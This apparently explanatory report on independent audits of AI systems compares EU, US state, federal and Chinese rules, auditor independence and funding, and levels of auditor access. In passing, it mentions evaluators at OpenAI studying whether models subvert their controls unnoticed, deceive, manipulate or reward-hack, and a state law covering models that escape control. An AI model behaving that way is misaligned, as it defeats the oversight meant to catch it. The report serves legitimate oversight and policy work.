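Companies must publish the results and can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, Grant Thornton's sales page for these audits. The Commission has used its power to fine, though slowly. In May 2026, two years after designating the shopping platform Temu, it fined the company €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. AliExpress had to pay €550 million in July.

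### Does the act cover the chat as well as the search?

OpenAI's declared figure of 159.1 million people counts users of ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine say these are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, since most people chat with the model and it often answers without searching the web. They see Snapchat as a precedent for a narrow reading, because the Commission designated it for its social network but not for its private messages.

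OpenAI's assessment might have to cover the chat function for either of two reasons. OpenAI must assess its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one of these. Alternatively, the chat may be part of the search engine itself. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, argued that a service can be a search engine even if it composes an answer instead of listing links. That argument is persuasive for answers that draw on the web, but weaker for conversations in which the model may not search at all, such as a teenager's conversation about loneliness. The risks to minors and mental well-being seem greatest in conversations like that.

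Outsiders cannot settle the question yet, because the European Commission still listed the text of its decision as "not yet available" on 6 November. Until the text is published, an auditor of ChatGPT would do best to include the chat as a related system and say so in the report. The hypothetical recruitment assistant is outside the act either way, because it is a separate product that uses a model through a paid connection.

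### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, splits the work of checking AI systems among developers, companies that build products and some of the organisations that use those products. It has no general requirement for a yearly outside audit.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not specify whether any of the evaluation must be external. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 requires developers who sign it to use independent external evaluators. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find anyone qualified. The act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since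 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act classifies products by their purpose. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is "high-risk", so the hypothetical recruitment assistant would be too. The hypothetical staffing firm would be its "provider", because it built the product and uses it under its own name. A provider must manage risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, and then carry out a conformity assessment to show that it has done so.

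For hiring software, the company does the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality system and documentation against the act, signs a declaration and registers the product in an EU database. The act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. A client who wants independent evidence about the hypothetical assistant will therefore have to ask for more than the declaration.

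The act also requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment, in which an organisation describes who a high-risk system will affect, how it could harm them and how the organisation will respond if it does. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public employment office that used the hypothetical assistant would have to complete the assessment before first use and send the results to the authorities. A private staffing firm normally would not, which is odd because a job matters so much to an applicant.

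The act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027. A company should plan for the new date but confirm it in the consolidated text of the act before relying on it.

### Illinois

The Illinois law applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. Only developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, need a yearly audit. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue would have to publish a transparency report but would not need an auditor.

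The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first passes the revenue threshold, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

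The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The act requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as potentially catastrophic. A developer could therefore set lax thresholds, follow them, and get a clean report. Company benchmarks create much the same weakness in the EU's platform audits. In both cases, the weakness arises because the law requires audits before there are agreed standards to audit against.

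The Illinois statute calls for audits in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for auditing AI. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says NIST's voluntary framework is the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says people still disagree about what the key risks are, and tests often don't measure what assessors want them to.

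The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's 6% ceiling would allow a fine of $30 million. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the state's fine.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only some of the harms that meet its thresholds for deaths and damage. The harm must also come from a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

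### California and Virginia regulate the auditors first

California's two laws of September 2026 do not require anyone to undergo an audit, and the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) states this explicitly. It directs a state agency to work out, by 1 January 2028, how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks that companies may choose to hire.

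The second law sets rules for auditors. From 1 January 2029, under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, and they must tell the client what they were unable to assess. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The register will show who the auditors are and how they work, but the law does not make their reports public.

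This law applies to any AI system and does not mention catastrophic risk. From 2029, someone who checked whether the hypothetical staffing firm's controls met California's discrimination law would probably have to register. A researcher who sent the assistant invented CVs out of curiosity probably would not, because nobody hired the researcher to do it.

SB 813 also shows why an auditor should read the final text of a law. An early version would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the version that became law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. A lawyer who relied on a summary of an earlier version could promise a client protection that the law doesn't provide.

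Virginia has not gone as far. HB 797, as printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), orders a legislative commission to study whether the state should set up a framework for verification organisations, possibly including licensing. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The study concerns standards for preventing injury and property damage, so it may not cover discrimination or privacy.

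### The proposals in Congress

No federal law required audits of frontier developers in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would oversee evaluations and have the power to stop a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest in one respect, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

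Unlike auditors under the Illinois arrangement, government evaluators would depend on Congress for their budget rather than on the developer for their fees. An auditor planning work for 2027 should watch these proposals but doesn't have to comply with them yet.

### China's pass marks

China has the most specific requirements of the jurisdictions covered here. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company may do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out how to carry out the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* (2024), which a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced in November 2025.

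The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern what the authorities call core socialist values, including threats to state power and national unity. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age, occupation or health. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, other people's rights (such as privacy) and reliability in sensitive uses. The company tests for them by sampling:

| What the company samples | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
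|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row is a sensible addition because without it a model could pass by refusing almost everything. Exact numbers also make two companies easier to compare than free-form reports do.

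But a single overall pass mark can hide a serious fault. The bank needs only 50 questions on each kind of discrimination. If 50 of its 2,000 questions are about age, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, answer everything else well and score 97.5%. An auditor who uses this method for the hypothetical recruitment assistant should set a separate pass mark for each harm.

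The standard also shows that a state can use an audit to control what people read. The same procedure checks a model's answers for prejudice against older people and for disloyalty to the government, and outsiders cannot see how the company classified them. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not the assessments. They can order corrections or suspend a service, and other laws allow fines.

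### Catastrophe in one law, elections in another

The Illinois law focuses on catastrophes and the Digital Services Act on people's rights, children and elections. The Illinois audit can leave out discrimination, but OpenAI must consider fundamental rights to comply with the Digital Services Act. A reader who compares only these two laws will conclude that American and European law differ in this way generally.

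This contrast oversimplifies the two legal systems, though. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Illinois law also addresses the first three. American law covers hiring discrimination in separate statutes, some of them aimed at AI. These include New York City's law on hiring audits and an Illinois ban, in force since January 2026, on employers using AI in ways that discriminate. The frontier act does not change such laws.

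The difference between laws about models and laws about uses matters more to an auditor. On both sides of the Atlantic, laws about the most capable models focus on catastrophic harm. Laws that deal with a platform's users or with decisions about individuals are the ones that cover rights. An auditor who reads only the laws about frontier models will therefore miss most of the social harms.

| Law | Who must act | Harms | Who checks, and when | What becomes public | Largest penalty |
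|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Illegal content; harm to rights, minors, well-being, elections and public security | Independent auditor, yearly; the duties reach ChatGPT in January 2027 | Audit report and company's response, minus confidential parts | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act: most capable models | Developers, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks | Developer; outside evaluators too under the voluntary code; since August 2025 | Little; most of it goes to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
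| EU AI Act: hiring software | Company that builds it | Harm to health, safety and rights | The company itself, before use; planned for December 2027 | Database entry | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act: rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private users | Harm to fundamental rights | The user itself, before first use; planned for December 2027 | Results go to the authorities | Set by national law |
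| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Whatever the relevant state law covers | No duty to have an audit; registration from 2029 | Register of auditors | Removal from the register |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Injury and property damage | Study only, due November 2026 | The law does not say | None |
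| US federal proposals | Frontier developers | Dangerous capabilities | Government evaluations | Not law | Not law |
| China's security assessment | Public services that could sway opinion | 31 risks, from political content to discrimination | The company or a firm it hires, before launch | Names of registered services | Suspension, plus fines under other laws |

### The complaint about fragmented rules

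Companies object that a developer who sells everywhere must follow different rules in each place. Levi and colleagues, lawyers who advise such companies, describe the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". When California's legislature considered an earlier version of its auditor bill, the Business Software Alliance also warned that audits were expensive and that the field was still developing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*.

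State frontier AI laws are fairly consistent with one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois used the same core template as California and New York, including the definitions and thresholds, so a developer can write one safety framework for all three. Illinois also bars its cities from adding rules about frontier models. It lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state finds that law equivalent and the law also requires independent audits.

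The reply mostly works for frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York frontier laws have no equivalent of the yearly audit, but a duty that exists in one state adds work without contradicting the others' laws. The objection would be much stronger if a second state required the same documents to be audited by a different method. A federal law might not prevent that, since none of the three proposals in Congress would override stricter state laws.

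Smaller companies that build products have a better case. If the hypothetical staffing firm recruits in New York City, Chicago and Paris, it needs an independent bias audit for New York, must avoid discriminatory uses of AI in Chicago, and will have to assess itself under the AI Act for Paris. These duties use different definitions and require different evidence, and no common template covers them all. The firm can still save some work by having its auditor test the rankings once, in enough detail for all three laws, and then write up the results separately for each.

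## Choosing who carries out the audit and who pays

The law sometimes specifies who must do an audit. New York City requires an independent auditor for AI hiring tools, whereas the EU's AI Act will let the hypothetical staffing firm assess its own recruitment assistant. Where the law doesn't specify, whoever commissions the audit must choose the auditor, and that choice affects which harms the audit covers. For example, a developer's own staff can find out what the company pays its data workers but have little reason to publish the figure, and a university team willing to publish it has no way to get it.

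### The candidates

Mökander and colleagues describe five institutional arrangements for independent audits: private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations. They don't recommend one over the others, and call for research into how well each works. The other auditors are the developer's own staff, university researchers, advocacy groups and journalists.

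| Candidate | What it can see | What it tends to cover | Who pays | What biases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Nearly everything | Offensive content, and whatever helps sales or compliance | The developer | Their careers and the company's reputation |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The client's questions, often about one rule | Usually the audited company | The wish to keep the client |
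| Government agency | Whatever its legal powers allow | The government's priorities | Taxpayers, the industry or both | Politics and budgets |
| Industry body | What its members share | Problems its members have in common | Members' fees | Members can leave |
| Non-profit evaluator | Public systems, plus what developers choose to open | The concerns of its founders and donors | Grants and donations | Donors' interests and the hope of further access |
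| International organisation | What its member countries permit | Harms that its members agree on | Member countries | Diplomacy |
| University researchers | Mostly outputs and published documents | Bias, unequal performance, offensive content | Universities and grants | A preference for famous models and publishable results |
| Advocacy groups and journalists | Outputs, users' accounts, leaked documents | Harm to particular people | Donors, members or readers | A reason to look for scandal |

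Private auditors have to keep improving their methods to win business, which helps in a field that changes so fast. But they also need good relations with the companies they audit, and Mökander and colleagues think this creates a risk of collusion. A government agency doesn't depend on the company for business, though it may face political pressure. An audit by an international organisation could replace several national ones, but the organisation's members would first have to agree on what counts as hate speech or unfair discrimination.

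The industry's own view leaves most of the decisions to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, says its members use outside assessors "where appropriate". Developers may choose the timing and depth of these assessments based on what seems most likely to produce useful test results. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it is much less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether the company has left something out.

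University researchers, advocacy groups and journalists can start an audit without permission, but they may face legal threats, and a company can ignore what they find. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours to protect good-faith auditors and researchers who follow established practice. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. The proposal includes a procedure for adjudicating reports, which is more necessary for AI than for ordinary software because people often disagree about whether an answer is a flaw.

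Different organisations can carry out different parts of the audit. Mökander and colleagues point out that a governance audit requires knowledge of how companies run and skill in talking to people, a model audit is highly technical, and an application audit usually requires expertise in the product's field. They suggest that the institutions that already test medical devices could also test those that contain generative AI. By the same reasoning, a specialist in hiring discrimination may well be a better auditor of the hypothetical recruitment assistant than a specialist in language models.

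### What developers report and what outsiders report

The best evidence on who covers which harms comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers reported on both their own models and other companies'.

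They used the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues list for a base system, from bias to data and moderation labour. Each report received a score from 0 to 3 for its detail on a category:

- 0: no evaluation.
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2: a concrete result with little about the method, such as a bare benchmark score.
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

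Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, in which the gap held in all seven categories. Depending on the category, the odds of reaching a given level of detail were about 9 to 106 times higher for outsiders' reports than for developers' (a difference of 2.22 to 4.66 in log-odds).

The comparison probably favors the outsiders. A developer's report gets a zero for every category it leaves out. But Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for work on each category, so a paper about bias does not seem to lose marks for ignoring electricity. If it did, an average of 2.64 would be almost impossible. The outsiders, except those who ran public leaderboards, also had to pass peer review. So outsiders explain their work far better on the subjects they choose, but each may cover only one.

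The score also measures how much detail developers report, not whether their tests are sound, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could get a 3 for fully describing a badly designed bias test, while one who ran an excellent test but published only the result would get a 2.

Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention from both developers and outsiders, and labour received the least. Only 15 of the 186 release reports from developers (8.06%) mentioned data and moderation work, and outsiders published almost nothing about it either. Outsiders can't report on this work unless a developer tells them how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for which tasks.

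Reporting has also become less detailed in some categories. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Some quarters contain only a few models, so a single company can move the average, but comparisons within companies also show a decline. Meta reported its bias tests well for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reporting by Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern.

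In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews, each lasting 45 to 90 minutes, with people from commercial and non-profit developers. One commercial interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product or directly affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment a touchy subject that companies prefer not to report on. Toxic output gets attention because it embarrasses the corporate customer.

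Other reasons were practical. Interviewees complained that most of the categories had no good tests, that new ones took a very long time to design, and that non-profits lacked staff. Some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact of the electricity. These difficulties are real for labour and privacy, where reliable methods are scarce, but they explain much less about the environment, because developers used to publish environmental figures and then stopped.

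Ten interviews is a small sample, and hardly anyone from outside Europe and North America took part. Still, the interviewees had no obvious reason to invent such unflattering motives.

A developer's legal form does not guarantee openness. Release reports from academic developers averaged 0.77, those from industry and non-profits 0.56 each, and those from government bodies 0.36. (The average for all developers' reports is also 0.77, but it is a separate figure.) Outsiders' testing has gaps too. They mostly test American models, then Chinese ones, and give little scrutiny to models from places with fewer resources. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some of their co-authors had helped to build models or run evaluations that appear in the study, and say that everyone's work went through the same procedure.

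The results suggest dividing the audit by type of harm. Outsiders can examine bias, unequal performance and offensive content without much help, but auditors need access from the developer to examine labour and environmental impacts.

### When the audited company pays

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many AI assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate. If one client left in anger, an auditor with 40 equally large clients would lose 2.5% of its income, while an auditor with two would lose half. Many AI assessors are closer to the second case. An auditor in that position can keep a client without falsifying anything, by agreeing to a narrower question or describing a serious fault as an area for improvement.

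Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities, so that an expert in cybersecurity could not pass as an expert in hiring discrimination.

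They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. It would be a non-profit whose standards need the government's approval, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. This seems the most useful of the proposals, because the others depend on somebody checking that auditors comply, and disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

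None of these measures changes who pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either evaluate themselves or choose their evaluator. If such a body collected a fee from every developer and assigned the auditors itself, an auditor would not lose the next contract for writing a harsh report. Developers could still lobby the body, though, and its independence would depend on who ran it.

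Donations are another way to fund evaluators without fees from developers. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, which should be enough to keep a non-profit evaluator going. But donors have interests too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators are tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two.

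Bak-Coleman mainly criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother then gives his shares to his sister and sets up an AI evaluation organisation with funding from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

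More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking the leading developers not to own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. These terms would rule out the crudest arrangements but don't specifically address the father's charity or the job offer.

Social ties between auditors and the companies they audit are harder to regulate than payments. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated a client's staff would normally have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few people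 for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

His verdict goes further than the evidence supports. METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research alarmed many people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So METR can publish findings that cause trouble for Anthropic. Nobody knows what it would do if a finding put its access at risk, and an evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to be tactful even if it isn't paid.

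### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

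*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto a publication, but it can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

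This last right matters because readers of an ordinary redacted report can't tell whether the missing text is a trade secret or an embarrassing result. The right lets someone who has read that text at least tell them which it resembles.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
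- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Goodfire's role as looking a lot like contract work. It also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but a company that has received such an offer would fail a strict test of independence.

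Some of the publication restrictions are unusual. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

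Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* clearly discloses the pilot's terms. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce, and it must approve each team member. Transluce keeps editorial control but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused, and it acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

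Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

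For an audit of social harms, though, the assessors' assignments are a bigger limitation than their access. OpenAI's first phase covers alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. None of the four assessors is assigned to examine discrimination, privacy, electricity use or the treatment of data workers. Transluce's assignment, manipulation, comes closest. Transluce also studies child safety, but not in this pilot. METR's remit at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and safety practices, which could in principle include a social harm, but METR's stated research interests are autonomous AI, monitoring and AI that speeds up its own development.

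Reuel and colleagues noticed the same pattern a year earlier. They looked at evaluations that developers had carried out with METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, but left them out of the study because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. As a result, the outsiders with the most access are not using it to investigate labour or the environment, the two subjects on which other outsiders cannot make progress without it. Anthropic's talks with Hugging Face, where several of the study's researchers work, might change this. Hugging Face also builds models, and its release reports averaged only 0.43 in the study, with a zero for labour.

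### An audit duty without a profession

Illinois has ordered yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. Much of the evidence supports this objection. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the current market for checking AI fragmented and largely ad hoc. A speaker at a Stanford workshop complained that no clear framework shows which evaluators people can trust, or on which subjects.

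People do this kind of work, as METR's reports show, but they lack the agreed training, common standards and power to strike off bad practitioners that make accounting a profession. The state laws will not provide these soon. California's register of auditors opens in 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits, and it covers audits of compliance with California's own laws. Companies that already certify other things want the work. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the White House's agreement with AI companies, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her question is fair, but she has a commercial interest in the answer because the company she runs sells accredited AI assessments.

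Liability could make auditors more careful, since they would have to pay for false assurances, but it could also make audits narrower. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by the US agency NTIA, mentions a suggestion that auditors who face liability should get questions as close as possible to yes or no. An auditor might then be asked whether a company published its safety framework, but not whether its product treats older applicants fairly, which is harder to answer with a yes or no.

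The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook how the most serious risks arise, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring audits, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Making every auditor fully independent would not fix that problem.

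The auditor's brief matters as much as the auditor's independence. CDT (2025) places assessments on a scale that runs from open exploration of possible harms, through structured and focused inquiries, to specific questions. A company that hires an independent auditor but asks only one specific question still controls most of the result. But with an open brief, two auditors may examine different things, and the company can dispute the findings more easily because it never agreed to a standard.

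### An auditor for the recruitment assistant

For the hypothetical recruitment assistant, the best choice is a private auditor who specialises in hiring tools and has no other business with the staffing firm or the model's developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites BABL AI as an example of a company that conducts third-party audits of automated hiring tools.

The other candidates are less suitable. The staffing firm's own staff know the product, but applicants and clients would have little reason to believe them, and New York's law rules them out. Journalists or an advocacy group could send the assistant invented CVs, but they couldn't watch in the firm's office to see whether recruiters read the applications at the bottom of the list. The firm can't hire a government agency. A university team would have excellent methods and might be cheaper, but it would work to an academic timetable and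 might prefer to study a novel question rather than the wrong closing dates the assistant gives in the chat.

The firm will have to pay, so the contract should limit what its money can buy. Hypothetical terms might be:

- The firm pays a fixed fee on fixed dates, whatever the auditor concludes.
- The fee makes up no more than 5% of the auditor's yearly income.
- Nobody on the audit team has worked for the firm or the developer in the past two years, and nobody accepts a job with either for a year afterwards.
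- The auditor chooses the test CVs and the groups to compare, and every red cell in the matrix stays in the scope.
- The firm may correct factual errors and redact applicants' personal data and genuine trade secrets. The auditor may say publicly where a redaction weakens the evidence.

The figures are matters of judgement, and a small specialist auditor may struggle to meet the 5% limit. If so, it should publish the actual share.

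The firm could also draw up a shortlist of three auditors and let its largest clients choose one. The clients want good candidates, so they have a reason to prefer a competent auditor, but they care more about the people the assistant puts forward than about those it wrongly rejects. An organisation that represents job seekers and a university researcher who studies discrimination should therefore review the plan before testing starts. Neither needs to see confidential data to notice that career breaks are missing from the list of tests.

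Even with these terms, the auditor will need the developer's cooperation to cover some of the scope. If the developer refuses to share its records, the report will list electricity use and data work as "not tested", however independent the auditor is.

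## Getting access to the system and the company

An auditor can use invented CVs to find out whether the hypothetical recruitment assistant ranks women below equally qualified men, but much of the rest of the audit depends on what the staffing firm and the developer let them see.

### Seven levels of access

Researchers often distinguish only between black-box access, where the auditor sees a system's inputs and outputs, and white-box access, where the auditor sees everything. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) find this too crude and describe seven levels of access in *Towards algorithm auditing*. They had in mind algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

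| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and descriptions of how the company built the system | Whether the company reports sensible steps | How the system behaves |
| 2. Model | Permission to send it invented inputs | Whether changing one detail changes the answer | How it treats the real mix of people |
| 3. Input data | The real inputs used to train and check it | Whether groups get different results | Whether those results were correct |
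| 4. Outcomes | The correct answers for those inputs | Whether it makes more mistakes about one group | Whether small changes in its settings would alter the findings |
| 5. Parameters | Control over the model's settings | How stable its results and explanations are | What goal the developer trained it to reach |
| 6. Learning goal | The training procedure and its goal | What greater fairness would cost in accuracy | The model's type and design |
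| 7. White box | Every detail of the model and its data | Whether the developer chose and built the model well | How managers made their decisions |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters a great deal in hiring. In the hypothetical case of two groups with 1,000 applicants each, the assistant put forward 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, but 50% of all applicants in group A and 20% in group B. An auditor with level 3 access would see only the overall rates and might wrongly conclude that the assistant passes over qualified people in group B more often than in group A. The auditor needs level 4 access to see the rates for qualified applicants.

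Level 4 is hard to reach because nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The auditor could ask experienced recruiters to rate a sample of CVs without seeing the rankings, but those recruiters may also be biased.

With generative AI, an auditor may have more access to a product than to the model underneath it. The hypothetical staffing firm can hand over its CVs, its rankings and its instructions to the model, which would give the auditor roughly level 4 access to the assistant. But the firm has only level 2 access to the developer's model, so it can't give the auditor any more access to the model than that.

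### Which level each audit needs

Mökander and colleagues condense the seven levels into three and match them to their three layers. A governance auditor gets the highest level, which includes access to staff, documents and premises, because the task is to judge how and why the developer built the model. A model auditor gets a medium level, which covers the model's parameters, training data and goals but not the company's internal processes. They think an application auditor usually needs only an ordinary paid connection to the product, and sometimes the input data, because the task is mainly to compare inputs with outputs.

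Koshiyama and colleagues consider white-box access more suitable for internal auditors and in-house consultants because it requires so much disclosure. Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors to have access to the whole organisation as well as the model. They argue that such access is not unusual, because auditors of IT departments already see all the material on a company's operations. This is a good argument for governance audits, which would otherwise involve little more than reading policy documents.

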